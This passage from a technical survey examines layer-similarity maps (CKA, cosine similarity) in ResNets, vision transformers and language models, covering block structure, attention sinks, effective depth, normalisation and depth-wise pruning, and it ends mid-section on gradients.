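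An outlier present in only one layer lowers CKA instead. If layers A and B both had the values a for the first four inputs, but the fifth input were at 10 in A and at 0 in B, CKA would drop from 1 to 0.05. The theorem by Davari and colleagues about moving part of the data covers this case. They present it as an explanation of block structure, but a block requires outliers that both layers share. Duplicated features can also give a component too much weight. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that duplication alone can drive linear CKA towards zero, even when the underlying features match exactly.

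### Training networks without block structure

If background colour produces the dominant images, making colour less reliable during training should weaken the block. Nguyen and colleagues randomly dropped colour channels from the training images and varied their brightness, contrast, saturation and hue. Large networks trained this way had much less block structure.

They also attacked the dominant component directly, by adding a penalty to the training loss:

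penalty = α · max(s − 0.2, 0)

Here s is the share of a layer's variance that lies along its first principal component, and α sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is zero unless s exceeds 20%. It applied to layers from the second stage onwards, where block structure usually occurs, and it eliminated the block. Networks trained with the penalty were slightly more accurate than those trained without it in all fourteen comparisons, four of which are shown in the table.

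| Training data | Network | Standard training | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 6% of the images | ResNet-38, ten times the base width | 80.3% | 81.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-38, ten times the base width | 95.7% | 95.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-164 | 94.4% | 94.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-224 | 74.0% | 75.2% |

Other changes to training had similar effects. Shake-Shake regularisation, which randomly mixes the outputs of parallel branches in each unit, eliminated the block at every size tested. Starting from a pretrained network reduced it, as did training on batches of 16 images instead of 128. States were also more similar across random seeds in networks trained with the penalty, with Shake-Shake or from a pretrained network.

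These results show that a large network can classify images well without block structure. It doesn't follow that block structure is harmful, because each of these changes could have improved accuracy in some other way. Nguyen and colleagues give the same warning.

The block also forms too early to reflect what a network finally learns. In a ResNet-110 trained for 300 passes through the data, some of the pattern was visible after the first pass, and the map changed little after the twentieth. The dominant images kept changing until much later, so maps from two points in training could look almost the same even though different images produced the bright square in each.

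### What the layers inside a block contribute

In their 2020 paper, Nguyen and colleagues also tested whether a network can do without the layers in its block. They deleted residual units one at a time, working backwards from the end of each stage. They kept the residual connections, so the input to a deleted unit passed to the next one. In networks with block structure, deleting units from the middle stage had little effect on test accuracy, which stayed flat across the block. Networks without block structure lost accuracy. Across random seeds, the size of the loss seemed to depend on how large and clear the block was. The accuracy of linear probes also improved little inside a block, which is consistent with the deletion results.

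Nguyen and colleagues concluded that block structure could indicate redundant modules. The deletion test shows that some units were removable, as measured by accuracy on CIFAR-10. But the 2022 results cast doubt on whether similarity between the units' states made them removable. In the networks tested, the high CKA came from at most a tenth of the images, so it cannot explain why the network still classified the others correctly after the deletions. The two findings seem more likely to have a common cause. A network with far more capacity than its task requires may develop both a dominant component and units it can do without. Deleting units from networks trained with the penalty would help separate these explanations, because those networks have spare capacity but no block.

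The layers in a block also don't simply pass their input on. The nonlinear step in these networks, called ReLU, sets negative values to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. If few of the values reaching ReLU inside a block were negative, the layers there would be nearly linear, and a single linear layer could replace several of them. Nguyen and colleagues found that ReLU set a similar share of values to zero inside and outside the block, so the layers inside it are still nonlinear. This result rules out only the simplest kind of redundancy, because a nonlinear layer can still add little to accuracy.

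Later work on a related pattern gives a better idea of what such layers might be doing. Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2023), in *The Tunnel Effect*, found that deep image classifiers divide into two parts. In VGG-19, a 19-layer convolutional network without residual connections, a linear probe on the seventh layer reached at least 98% of the network's final accuracy on CIFAR-10. They call the later part the tunnel. In a simpler network with 12 hidden layers, they also found, using CKA, that the states in the tunnel were similar to one another.

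Probe accuracy hardly changed in the tunnel of VGG-19, but the states of images in the same class moved closer together, and the centres of the classes moved further apart. The number of directions with non-negligible variance fell to roughly the number of classes. These changes could make the states of successive layers similar without any dominant images. However, the count doesn't rule out a single dominant direction, because it includes every direction whose variance is above a small fraction of the largest.

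Masarczyk and colleagues then reset the weights of the tunnel layers to their values before training, and accuracy fell considerably. This is a harsher test than deleting a residual unit, because VGG-19 has no path around a reset layer and the images must pass through its untrained weights. Still, it shows that the trained network depended on what those layers had learned. They also trained shorter networks from scratch. These did about as well as the full network unless they were shorter than the part before the tunnel, so the task itself did not require the extra layers.

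The tunnel matters more on tasks the network was not trained for. When Masarczyk and colleagues tested CIFAR-10 networks on ten classes from CIFAR-100, linear probes in most experiments worked best on the last layer before the tunnel and got worse inside it. In another experiment, they trained VGG-19 on five classes of CIFAR-10 and then on the other five, after which it did poorly on the first five. They then retrained only a linear classifier on the first five classes. Accuracy recovered to 74.4% with the classifier placed just before the tunnel, but only to 56.1% with it placed after the tunnel, even though the tunnel layers came from the network as it was before training on the second five classes. So once the earlier layers had changed, even tunnel layers trained on the first five classes made those classes harder to tell apart.

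In image networks, block structure arose when a large network was trained on relatively little data, a condition that may not hold for language models. Nguyen and colleagues limit their 2022 conclusions to such networks and leave language models, which have much larger and more varied training data, to further work.

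## Blocks in the similarity maps of transformers

Transformers trained on far more data than the ResNets above also have bright squares on their similarity maps. The position and sharpness of the squares differ between image models, encoder language models and decoder language models. In many decoders, which generate text from left to right, the first token is a counterpart to the dominant images. Its state vector becomes hundreds or thousands of times longer than those of the other tokens, and on some kinds of CKA map that token alone could produce a bright square.

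### Vision transformers

A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and treats each patch as a token. Raghu and others used CKA maps to compare vision transformers with convolutional networks in 2021, and some of the work on language models described below adopted their approach. Later studies disagree on where the similar layers are. In a short survey in *Does the VGGT Family Need All Its Layers?*, Zhang, Caesar and colleagues (2026) report that two groups found that states change little in the deeper layers, one in models trained on labelled images and the other in models trained to fill in masked patches. Other comparisons found that the pattern varies with architecture, training method and model size.

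Zhang and colleagues studied three models of the VGGT family, which estimate camera positions and the 3D structure of a scene from several photographs. The part they tested has 48 layers in VGGT and VGGT-Ω and 36 in π³. They made 3,018 shortened models, each missing one run of consecutive layers, to cover every possible run, and measured the errors on indoor and outdoor scenes. They plotted the damage on a grid, with the first deleted layer on one axis and the last on the other. All three models had a broad square of low damage among the early layers and a narrower band near the end. Deletions that included the layers in between did more harm.

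For each run, they also compared the state entering it with the state leaving it, using CKA, cosine similarity, a version of CCA and a score based on the squared difference. All four measures showed roughly the same two regions, but with different edges. In VGGT-Ω, cosine similarity and CCA correlated above 0.90 with the measured damage. CKA's correlation was slightly lower, but its values were closest to the damage, with an average error of 0.12 compared with about 0.25 for the other two.

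Choosing layers by CKA gave the same deletions in the final compressed models as choosing them by measured damage. Both methods removed 18 of the 48 layers in VGGT-Ω. After Zhang and colleagues fitted a linear correction to bridge each gap, the average position error was 0.33 metres, compared with 0.31 for the intact model.

This is much better evidence that similarity predicts which layers can be removed than the ResNet experiments provide. However, for two of the models, the selection also depended on test results. These models have a few extra tokens for camera and other global information. Zhang and colleagues made one map from all tokens together and another that gave the extra tokens and the image patches equal weight. They then tested the deletions each map suggested and kept the less damaging ones.

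### Encoder models after fine-tuning

Encoder models such as RoBERTa and ALBERT process a whole text at once, with attention in both directions. Researchers usually fine-tune them for a particular task. In *Fine-Tuned Transformers Show Clusters of Similar Representations Across Layers* (2021), Phang, Liu and Bowman compared the layers of such models by applying CKA to the states of the CLS token, a marker at the start of the text that the model uses for classification. On nearly all tasks, the maps of fine-tuned RoBERTa and ALBERT had bright squares along the diagonal.

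In an ALBERT model fine-tuned on RTE, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the later layers' states were highly dissimilar to those at any layer of the original model. Two fine-tuning runs with different random seeds still had similar states in their later layers, whereas in the ResNets the states inside the blocks differed from seed to seed. The comparison is not quite fair, because both fine-tuning runs started from the same pretrained model.

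ALBERT is also unusual in using the same weights in every layer, so a boundary between two squares on its map cannot mean that the layers on either side have learned different operations. This is another reason to be cautious about interpreting squares as separate phases of processing, which is how *CAST* interprets them in decoders.

### Where a block ends in a decoder

Two recent pruning methods start from similarity maps of decoder language models, but neither measures the edges of a bright square directly.

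*Sliding-Window Merging for Compacting Patch-Redundant Layers in LLMs* (Ding, Sun and colleagues, 2026) presents CKA maps of Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and two sizes of Vicuna, a chat model built on Llama. All four had bright patches among the middle layers. An earlier version, *A Sliding Layer Merging Method for Efficient Depth-Wise Pruning in LLMs* (Ding, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), also reports that the first two layers and the last one were less similar to the rest.

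Ding and colleagues conclude that the layers in a patch are functionally redundant and suggest two reasons. The first is that each layer's update is small compared with the state, which explains why neighbouring layers are similar but not why the first and last layers of a long run are. The second is that neighbouring layers receive similar gradients during training and end up computing equivalent functions. A CKA map of the states is only weak evidence for this second explanation.

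Their method starts near the output and merges a layer with the one before it. It runs the merged model on ten text samples and uses cosine similarity to compare its final states with the original model's. As long as the similarity stays above a threshold, the method keeps adding layers to the merge, one at a time. When the similarity falls below the threshold, the method keeps the merge, including the layer that caused the drop, and starts a new one.

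A lower threshold produces longer merges. Ding and colleagues choose the threshold by searching on validation data, given how many layers they want to remove. The merge boundaries therefore depend on the target compression and need not match the edges of any bright square in the CKA maps. Ding and colleagues use the maps only to motivate the method and to help decide which layers at the ends to protect.

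The merge starts from the weights of the earliest layer in the window, θᵢ, and adds the difference between each later layer and that one:

θ* = θᵢ + (θᵢ₊₁ − θᵢ) + … + (θⱼ − θᵢ)

Merging two layers cancels θᵢ and leaves θᵢ₊₁, which is the same as deleting the earlier layer. Merging three gives θᵢ₊₁ + θᵢ₊₂ − θᵢ, which is not a simple deletion.

At a pruning rate of 20%, the merging method lowered Llama-2-7B's average accuracy on seven commonsense tests from 66.8% to 61.9%. Shortened LLaMA, which deletes the layers that seem to affect the model's loss least, lowered it to 58.4%. At a rate of 35%, the two scored about the same, 51.9% for merging and 52.3% for deletion.

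Yun, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locality-Aware Redundancy Pruning for LLM Depth Compression*, do divide the layers using the map itself. They ran 128 passages of 2,048 tokens from C4 through five models. For every pair of layers, they computed the cosine similarity between each token's two states and averaged over the tokens. If S̄ is the average over all pairs of different layers, their Representation Locality Score is

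RLS = −log₂ S̄

Their pruning method, LoRP, groups the layers by spectral clustering, a standard technique for dividing items into a chosen number of clusters based on their pairwise similarities. LoRP uses two clusters if RLS is at least 1, three if it is between 0.7 and 1, and four if it is lower. The table includes S̄, calculated from the published RLS values.

| Model | Layers | S̄ | RLS | Clusters |
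|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 0.45 | 1.149 | 2 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 32 | 0.52 | 0.941 | 3 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 40 | 0.53 | 0.926 | 3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 36 | 0.62 | 0.685 | 4 |
| Qwen3-14B | 40 | 0.64 | 0.644 | 4 |

RLS does not measure where on the map the similar layers are. A map with a similarity of 0.5 everywhere has an RLS of 1, and so does one where half the pairs score 1 and the other half score 0. Yun and colleagues acknowledge that models with the same RLS can have quite different maps, so they use the full map for clustering.

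The number of clusters doesn't count the blocks either. The Qwen models have the highest similarity across the whole map and get the most clusters, while Llama-3.1-8B gets the fewest. This makes sense for pruning because LoRP begins by deleting one layer from each cluster, so more clusters spread the deletions over more of the network. Yun and colleagues derived the cut-offs from results on these five models, and Qwen3-8B only just falls into the four-cluster group. But the rule also gave the best number of clusters for Gemma-2-9B, which they had held out.

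The choice of text mattered much less. LoRP selected the same seven layers of Llama-3.1-8B for deletion with 32 to 512 passages, three passage lengths and either of two text collections. Its selection for Qwen3-8B also stayed the same.

Deleting those seven layers from Qwen3-8B raised its average perplexity on three datasets from 13.7 to 27.9. Deleting the seven layers with the lowest Block Influence, those whose input and output have the most similar directions, raised it to 262.7. So using the whole map worked considerably better than scoring each layer on its own. Shortened LLaMA, which does not use a map, reached an even lower perplexity of 21.1, but its accuracy on nine question-answering tests was slightly lower than LoRP's.

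The choice of measure also affects which models appear most uniform. The Qwen models have the highest cosine similarities in the table, but Usama and Jung's CKA map of Qwen3-4B had few highly similar pairs. Gahtan and colleagues also found that the two measures gave different results for Qwen3.5-9B. This may be because the states in Qwen models have a large component that all tokens share, which raises cosine similarity but not CKA.

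### How the first token can produce a bright square

The weights of an attention head must add up to 1, so even a head with nothing useful to contribute has to attend to some token. In many language models, such heads attend mostly to the first token, which is often a beginning-of-sequence marker (BOS). The vector that heads read from this token is close to zero, so attending to it adds almost nothing to the residual stream. A token that attracts attention in this way is called an attention sink.

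In *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) studied how such sinks relate to the size of the states. They ran about 7,500 GSM8K problems through six models with 410 million to 8 billion parameters. At each layer, they recorded the length of the BOS state and the share of heads that gave BOS at least 30% of their attention on average. They also computed the entropy of the token states, which is low when nearly all of their squared length lies along a few directions.

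In an early layer, the length of the BOS state typically rose by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. At about the same depth, entropy fell and most heads became sink heads, which focus their attention on BOS. Across layers, changes in BOS length had a correlation of −0.9 with changes in entropy and 0.58 with changes in the share of sink heads. This happened at a fixed layer in each model, such as layer 5 in Pythia-410M, whatever the text. Near the end of the network, the BOS state went from more than 1,000 times as long as the other tokens' states to less than 10 times as long, mainly because the other states grew.

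Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues also prove that one very long state must lower the entropy. Let M be the squared length of the first token's state and R the sum of the squared lengths of all the others. Then at least M / (M + R) of the total squared length lies along a single direction. If the first token's state has length 100 and 512 other tokens have states of length 1, this share is at least 10,000 / 10,512, or about 95%. The full bound is higher if the other states point partly in the same direction as the first.

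To test the cause, they removed the MLP's contribution to the BOS token in the first layer of Llama-3-8B. The BOS state stayed within twice the length of the other tokens' states, and the share of sink heads fell from at least 85% to zero. Entropy stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 instead of falling to 0.02. They give these values in bits but label some of the plots as normalised entropy, and 0.5 bits would still mean strong compression. In Pythia-410M and Qwen2-7B, the long state forms in several stages, and they had to remove every stage to eliminate the compression. They also report that sinks sometimes remained after the compression had gone, so the long state does not fully explain the sinks.

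These measurements describe one layer at a time, so applying them to similarity maps is an inference. Suppose the matrices for CKA have a row for every token, and 512 ordinary tokens have completely unrelated states in two layers. In each layer, these states have length 1, lie along a single line and average to zero. The first token's state is r times as long and perpendicular to that line. Then

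CKA ≈ r⁴ / (r⁴ + 512²)

CKA is 0.04 when r is 10 and 0.997 when r is 100. The first token dominates CKA once r exceeds the square root of the number of ordinary tokens (about 23 here), or at a smaller r if the ordinary tokens' states vary in more than one direction.

Two layers that both have the long first state would therefore look almost identical. A layer with it would look very different from one without it, even if the ordinary tokens were the same in both. The map would have a bright square that starts where the first token's state grows and ends where the other states reach a similar length. As with the dominant images, debiased CKA would not prevent this if the matrices included several texts.

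The maps by Ding and colleagues have roughly this shape, with similar middle layers and distinct ones at both ends. The fit is not exact, because Llama-3-8B already produces the long state in its first layer, whereas Ding and colleagues describe the first two layers as distinct. Gemma-7B also differs from the other models in that all its token states are very long at the start, and the imbalance arises because the states of the ordinary tokens shrink.

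This effect has less influence on other maps. In the cosine maps by Yun and colleagues, the first token is only 1/2,048 of each average. The angular-distance maps by Gromov and colleagues use only the last token. Usama and Jung average over passages of equal length, so centring removes a constant first-token state. High similarity on these maps needs another explanation.

Even where the first token does produce the square, the layers inside it could still be partly redundant. Sok, Yeom and colleagues (*Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*, 2026) removed attention heads one at a time from three language models and found that removing the heads that focused most on BOS hardly changed MMLU scores. These heads were mostly in the later layers. In Gemma-3-4B, removing the one-eighth of heads that focused most on BOS lowered average accuracy on eight tests only from 64.8% to 64.1%. The first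 token's long state vector could therefore both brighten the map and serve as a sink for heads that do little.

### Four controls for a similarity map

Four changes to the calculation help separate similarity among ordinary tokens from the effect of a few very long states. Nguyen and colleagues used versions of the first, third and fourth on their image networks.

| Control | What it suggests if the square disappears | What it can miss |
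|---|---|---|
| Leave out the position-0 token | The first token produced the square | Long states at other positions |
| Rescale every token's state to length 1 | A few long states produced the square | Directions that many tokens share |
| Remove the top principal component from each layer | The similarity was mostly along one direction | Several long states with different directions |
| Use cosine similarity or angular distance instead of CKA | The square depends on how CKA weights tokens or directions | A component common to all tokens, which raises cosine similarity everywhere |

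The first control should keep the token in the model's input and leave only its state out of the matrices. Removing the token from the input changes every other state, and Sok and colleagues cite evidence that doing so can also make a model trained with BOS substantially worse.

Leaving out position 0 may not be enough. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) describes additional sinks in some language models that behave differently from the one at BOS. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues note that a model can have several very long states, so the compressed states may occupy a few directions instead of one. Rescaling every token handles these cases better because it does not require knowing where the long states are.

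Rescaling can also make layers look more alike, as it did for Gemma-3-12B in the test by Gahtan and colleagues. This could happen if the state vectors were long in some layers but not in others.

Removing the top principal component is the hardest of these controls to interpret. The component may contain real information about the text, so a square that disappears with it was not necessarily an artefact. Comparing the result with a map that leaves out the states with the largest norms would help to determine whether it was.

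### Features that recur across families

Runs of highly similar layers appear in all three families, but their position varies. They are in the middle of the decoders that Ding and colleagues studied, mostly among the early layers of the VGGT models, and near the end of some other vision transformers. The number of layers involved also varies widely, even between decoders of similar size. A distinct final layer is common in decoders, but there is less evidence for it in the other families.

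The training objective may explain some of these differences. *Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) compared Pythia-410M, BERT-base and Mamba-370M, a language model that uses a recurrent mechanism instead of attention. In Pythia and Mamba, which both learn to predict the next token, measures such as entropy changed markedly in the middle layers. They changed much less in BERT, an encoder that learns to fill in masked words.

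Skean and colleagues also found that entropy drops at mid-depth in image transformers trained to predict an image piece by piece. They conclude that the training objective matters more than whether the data are text or images. Mamba has no attention heads, so attention sinks cannot cause the changes in its middle layers.

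## Why the states of later layers are alike: accumulation, norm growth and normalisation

The later states of a transformer would be alike even if every layer contributed equally and no token's state had an unusually large norm. Each state is a running sum, and adding one more term changes a sum of many terms less than a sum of few. To distinguish redundancy from this effect, we need to know how similar the states would be if no layer were redundant.

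### A network in which every layer contributes equally

Suppose every layer adds an update of length 1, perpendicular to all the others, and ignore the embedding. Write h(l) for the state after l layers. By Pythagoras' theorem, its length is √l. A later state h(m) contains the same l updates plus m − l new ones that are perpendicular to them, so the inner product of h(l) and h(m) is l. Dividing by the two lengths gives

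cos(h(l), h(m)) = l / (√l · √m) = √(l/m)

CKA depends on how the updates vary between inputs. Suppose that updates from different layers are uncorrelated and that every layer's updates have the same covariance matrix Σ. The covariance between h(l) and h(m) is then lΣ, and

CKA(h(l), h(m)) = ‖lΣ‖² / (‖lΣ‖ ‖mΣ‖) = l/m

Gahtan and colleagues derive the CKA formula. The cosine formula and the numbers in the table follow from the same assumptions by simple arithmetic and are not measurements of any model.

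| States compared, in a 32-layer network | CKA | Cosine similarity | Angular distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.250 |
| 31 and 32 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.057 |
| 8 and 16 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.250 |
| 16 and 24 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.196 |
| 24 and 32 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.167 |

The angular distance between the input and output of these eight-layer runs falls from 0.25 for the first run to 0.167 for the last. Gromov and colleagues delete the run whose input and output are most similar, so their method would pick the last eight layers, although all 32 contribute equally. Block Influence has the same bias, falling from 0.29 for layer 2 to 0.016 for layer 32.

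This network's CKA map would get steadily brighter, with no sharp edges, towards the corner that compares the last layers with one another. States 26 to 32 would all have a CKA above 0.8 with one another, and so would roughly the last fifth of the states in a network of any depth. Accumulation can explain why later layers look alike, but not why some maps have sharp boundaries, a bright square in the middle or a dark final row.

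### Effective depth

Gahtan and colleagues use this thought experiment as a yardstick for real models. They define ρ(k) as the average CKA of all pairs of layers that are k layers apart. For a network with L layers, the effective depth is

D = L / (1 + 2 · Σₖ (1 − k/L) · ρ(k))

where k runs from 1 to L − 1. There is a simpler way to read this formula. If we replace every cell of the map with the average of all cells at the same distance from the diagonal, D is 1 divided by the mean cell of the resulting map. (The averaging leaves the overall mean unchanged, so D is also 1 divided by the mean cell of the original map.) D is 1 if all pairs of layers have a CKA of 1, and L if all pairs of different layers have a CKA of 0.

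With equal and uncorrelated updates, the mean cell is (L + 1) / 2L, so

D = 2L / (L + 1)

This reference value is 1.94 for 32 layers, and it stays below 2 however deep the network is.

Gahtan and colleagues measured effective depth in sixteen decoders with 70 million to 27 billion parameters, using 10,000 passages of educational web text. In fifteen models, it was 21% to 44% below the reference, so their states were more alike than accumulation alone would make them. In Gemma-3-12B, it was 17% above the reference. The table gives the gap to the reference for seven of the models, before and after three controls. A positive gap means the states are more alike than in the reference.

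| Model | Layers | Effective depth | Gap | Gap, second token only | Gap, tokens rescaled to length 1 | Gap, top component removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 24 | 1.42 | 26% | 14% | 42% | 37% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 32 | 1.14 | 41% | 35% | 41% | 36% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 1.48 | 24% | 41% | 41% | 39% |
| Mistral-7B | 32 | 1.53 | 21% | 33% | 42% | 35% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 32 | 1.15 | 41% | 16% | 44% | 39% |
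| Qwen3.5-27B | 64 | 1.35 | 31% | 16% | 44% | 38% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 48 | 2.29 | −17% | 42% | 34% | 31% |

The cells of OLMo-2-7B's map average 0.88 (1/1.14), compared with 0.52 for the reference. Neither a long first-token state nor a single dominant direction explains this large difference. All sixteen models were below the reference after Gahtan and colleagues rescaled the tokens, and also after they removed the top principal component.

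In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the first token widened the gap. The large norm of that token's state had therefore made the layers look less alike, whereas it makes them look more alike on a map with a row for every token. This is probably because the passages differed in length, which distorts the averages only in the layers where the first token's state has a large norm. The control that uses only the second token is harder to interpret, because that token's state depends on only the first two tokens of each passage.

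Gahtan and colleagues then tested which of the reference's assumptions fail in real models. They replaced the equal update sizes with those measured in each model, with and without the embedding, and the models still fell 17% to 77% below the new reference. When they also included the measured similarity between updates, the reference dropped below every model. They conclude that correlated updates largely explain the gap. They report the average CKA between neighbouring layers' updates for six models, and it ranged from 0.60 to 0.85.

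The accounting is rough, because the models' values were 3% to 89% above this last reference. Updates that are "correlated" in the sense of having a high CKA can also still point in completely different directions.

Gahtan and colleagues warn that a low effective depth doesn't mean a model uses few of its layers. Models with at least 7 billion parameters have an effective depth of less than 5% of their layers, but the 32-layer reference network, which uses all its layers equally, has an effective depth of only 6% of its layers. Effective depth is also a poor guide to which layers can be deleted. Skipping the four layers of Llama-3.1-8B that ranked lowest by their influence on effective depth raised its perplexity from 4.6 to 34,625, while skipping the four with the lowest Block Influence raised it to 10.0.

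### Why later updates are small compared with the state

Pre-normalisation keeps updates from growing along with the residual stream. Each sublayer rescales its input, so multiplying the state by ten doesn't change the sublayer's output. The size of the output depends on the layer's weights and the state's direction, but not on the state's length.

*Transformers Get Stable* (2024) derives that, in pre-normalised transformers, the variance of the state grows in proportion to the number of layers while the variance of each layer's output stays constant. The paper concludes that layers near the end of the model affect its output much less. In the final sum, however, a late update of length 1 counts as much as an early one. Early layers have more influence only because their updates also affect the outputs of later layers.

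How fast the state's length grows depends on how the updates line up. If each update has length 1, the state after l layers has length √l when the updates are all perpendicular to each other and length l when they all point the same way. Growth faster than linear requires later layers to produce larger outputs.

A late layer could keep its relative influence by learning larger weights, but most training procedures include weight decay, which works against this by shrinking all weights slightly at every step. Weight decay therefore plausibly contributes to the small late updates, though its contribution has not been measured.

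Measured update sizes are close to what accumulation predicts. In the network with equal perpendicular updates, the update of layer l is 1/√l times as long as the state it produces. This ratio averages 0.47 over 12 layers, 0.31 over 32 and 0.23 over 64. Gahtan and colleagues measured averages of 0.54 in Pythia-160M (12 layers), 0.31 in Qwen3.5-4B and 0.37 in Llama-3.1-8B (32 layers each), and 0.18 in Qwen3.5-27B (64 layers). These averages can hide differences within a model, and Csordás and colleagues found that the second half of Llama 3.1 contributes far less than the first.

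### The curse of depth

Sun, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models*, argue that pre-normalisation makes the deeper layers of language models ineffective. They deleted one layer at a time from Qwen3, Llama-2 and DeepSeek models. Deleting a layer after about the eighteenth hardly changed the MMLU score, while deleting an early one often did serious damage. They also found that angular distances between layers shrink with depth. In Qwen3-8B, nearly half of the layers were less than 0.2 from the layer before.

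The distances are weaker evidence than the deletions. Taken at face value, 0.2 is not a small distance between neighbouring states. In the network with equal perpendicular updates, every state from the third onwards is less than 0.2 from the state before it.

Their theoretical argument is about derivatives. The derivative of a layer's output with respect to its input is

∂x(l+1)/∂x(l) = I + J

where I is the identity matrix and J describes how the update changes when the input changes. Normalisation divides by the size of the state, so J shrinks as the state grows. In Llama-2-7B, Sun and colleagues plotted the derivatives and found that those of deep layers are close to I. They infer that these layers behave almost like identity mappings and cannot make meaningful transformations.

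This inference seems too strong. If the state becomes ten times as long, J falls to a tenth of its size, but the update stays the same. A layer with a small J responds weakly to an input change of a given size, but it may still add a large update.

The claim about how fast the state grows also has a problem. The paper's abstract describes the growth of the variance as exponential. Its formula, with σ(k) for the standard deviation of the state entering layer k, is

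σ²(l) ∝ (1 + 1/σ(1)) · (1 + 1/σ(2)) · … · (1 + 1/σ(l−1))

If σ grew exponentially, these factors would approach 1 so quickly that the product would stop growing, a contradiction. The formula instead implies that the product grows in proportion to l², which is the rate when all updates point the same way. Sun and colleagues' stated bounds are wider, allowing anything from linear to exponential growth.

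Their best evidence is an experiment. They trained two Llama-style models with 130 million parameters that differed only in where the normalisation was. One used pre-normalisation. The other used post-normalisation, which normalises the residual stream itself after each addition:

x(l+1) = LayerNorm(x(l) + f(x(l)))

Post-normalisation resets the size of the state after each addition. In the pre-normalised model, the later layers had similar states, and deleting almost any single layer after the first had little effect on ARC-Easy, a test of simple science questions. In the post-normalised model, the early layers had similar states and could be deleted with little effect, while the later layers had distinct states and deleting them did more harm. BERT-Large, an older post-normalised encoder, showed the same pattern when its layers were deleted.

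So the position of the normalisation affects both the similarity map and how much deleting layers harms the model. But post-normalisation moved the redundant layers to the start of the network rather than removing them. It is also difficult to train at great depth, and *KiteNorm* (2026) notes that pre-normalisation has largely replaced it because pre-normalisation's gradients are better behaved. That paper tries to make post-normalisation usable again by limiting the variance of the states, and tests this on models of up to 1.3 billion parameters.

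### LayerNorm Scaling

Sun and colleagues propose a remedy, LayerNorm Scaling, which multiplies the normalised input of each sublayer in layer l by 1/√l. They report that this slowed the growth of the variance in a 130-million-parameter model and led to better pretraining results than earlier normalisation methods in models of up to 7 billion parameters.

This method may not make later layers matter more, because it also gives them smaller inputs. Suppose each layer's update shrinks in proportion to its input, and the updates are otherwise equal and uncorrelated. Layer l then adds 1/l to the variance instead of 1, the CKA between states 31 and 32 rises from 0.97 to 0.99, and the relative size of the last update falls from 0.18 to 0.09. Training could offset this by making the weights of later layers larger, so the method's effect on those layers has to be measured.

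An independent test found that LayerNorm Scaling made later layers less important. In *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?*, Kapl, Angelis and colleagues (2025) trained models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters, with and without the scaling. To test how early in the network the answer is settled, they fitted a small linear correction to each layer's state and fed the result directly to the output stage. The models with LayerNorm Scaling reached their best accuracy at an earlier layer than the standard models, and scored lower on Csordás and colleagues' measure of how late in the network computation happens.

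The effect on quality was mixed. In the larger model, the loss on held-out text barely changed (1.97 compared with 1.96). Accuracy fell from 13.8% to 11.0% on mathematical word problems but rose from 34.8% to 44.4% on synthetic reasoning tasks. Kapl and colleagues call the gains minor, which understates the improvement on the reasoning tasks.

Comparisons at greater depth also favour plain pre-normalisation. *LayerRoPE* (2026) trained networks with up to 512 layers to test its own method. Models with LayerNorm Scaling got worse beyond 96 layers, whereas pre-normalised models kept improving up to 256 and got worse only at 512. Training of post-normalised models diverged at 192 layers and above. The drop in loss from 96 to 256 layers suggests that the later layers of a pre-normalised model do something useful.

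*Bounded Hyperbolic Tangent* (2026) replaces the normalisation with a function whose output stays within a fixed range. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, the variance stays lower than with LayerNorm Scaling. But judging by the results for LayerNorm Scaling, slower growth of the state is not enough to make a model rely more on its later layers.

### Growing the network during training

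Kapl and colleagues mainly study a different remedy, which changes the training procedure but not the final architecture. Training starts with four layers. At intervals, the procedure copies four existing layers, inserts the copies in the middle, and continues training the whole network. An existing method, MIDAS, copies the middle group of four. Kapl and colleagues propose a variant, LIDAS, which copies the four layers around the exact midpoint, even if they span two groups. The results below are for the models with 1.7 billion parameters and 24 layers.

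| Training method | Loss on held-out text | Questions answered from memory (F1) | Word problems | Synthetic reasoning tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1.96 | 18.6 | 13.8% | 34.8% |
| MIDAS | 1.97 | 18.5 | 16.1% | 40.9% |
| LIDAS | 1.96 | 19.1 | 18.6% | 47.3% |

The grown models predicted text about as well as the standard one and did better at reasoning. They also took less computation to train, because the network was shallow for part of the time. MIDAS trained 1.29 times as fast as the standard method.

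Kapl and colleagues found that the grown models depend more on their last layers. On a synthetic task of tracking variables' values, the standard model reached its final accuracy by layer 18, whereas the accuracy of both grown models rose until the last layer. Reading the answer out at layer 18 is similar to deleting all later layers, except that the fitted correction makes the test more lenient. Growing the models therefore made removing their late layers more harmful to accuracy.

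Its effect on the maps is less clear. Kapl and colleagues compared each attention sublayer's output with the residual stream and found a cycle in the middle of the network, where the output's relative size rose from the first layer to the last in each group of four. In MIDAS, the output of the first layer in a group was roughly perpendicular to the stream or pointed slightly against it. The states could still be very similar despite this pattern in the updates, as they are in the network with perpendicular updates.

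The better reasoning scores don't prove that using late layers more improves reasoning. Growing also leads the network to repeat similar computations in successive groups of layers, and this repetition could explain the better scores. LayerNorm Scaling is a partial counterexample, since it improved the larger model's synthetic reasoning scores while shifting its computation to earlier layers.

### Do late layers get poorer gradients?

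Ahmad, Cao and Yun (2026), in *CascadeFormer*, look for the cause in the gradients, the signals that tell each layer how to change its weights during training. Let g(l) be the gradient of the loss with respect to the state entering layer l, in a network whose output state is x(N). In a residual network,

g(l) = g(N) + Σₖ J(k)ᵀ g(k+1)

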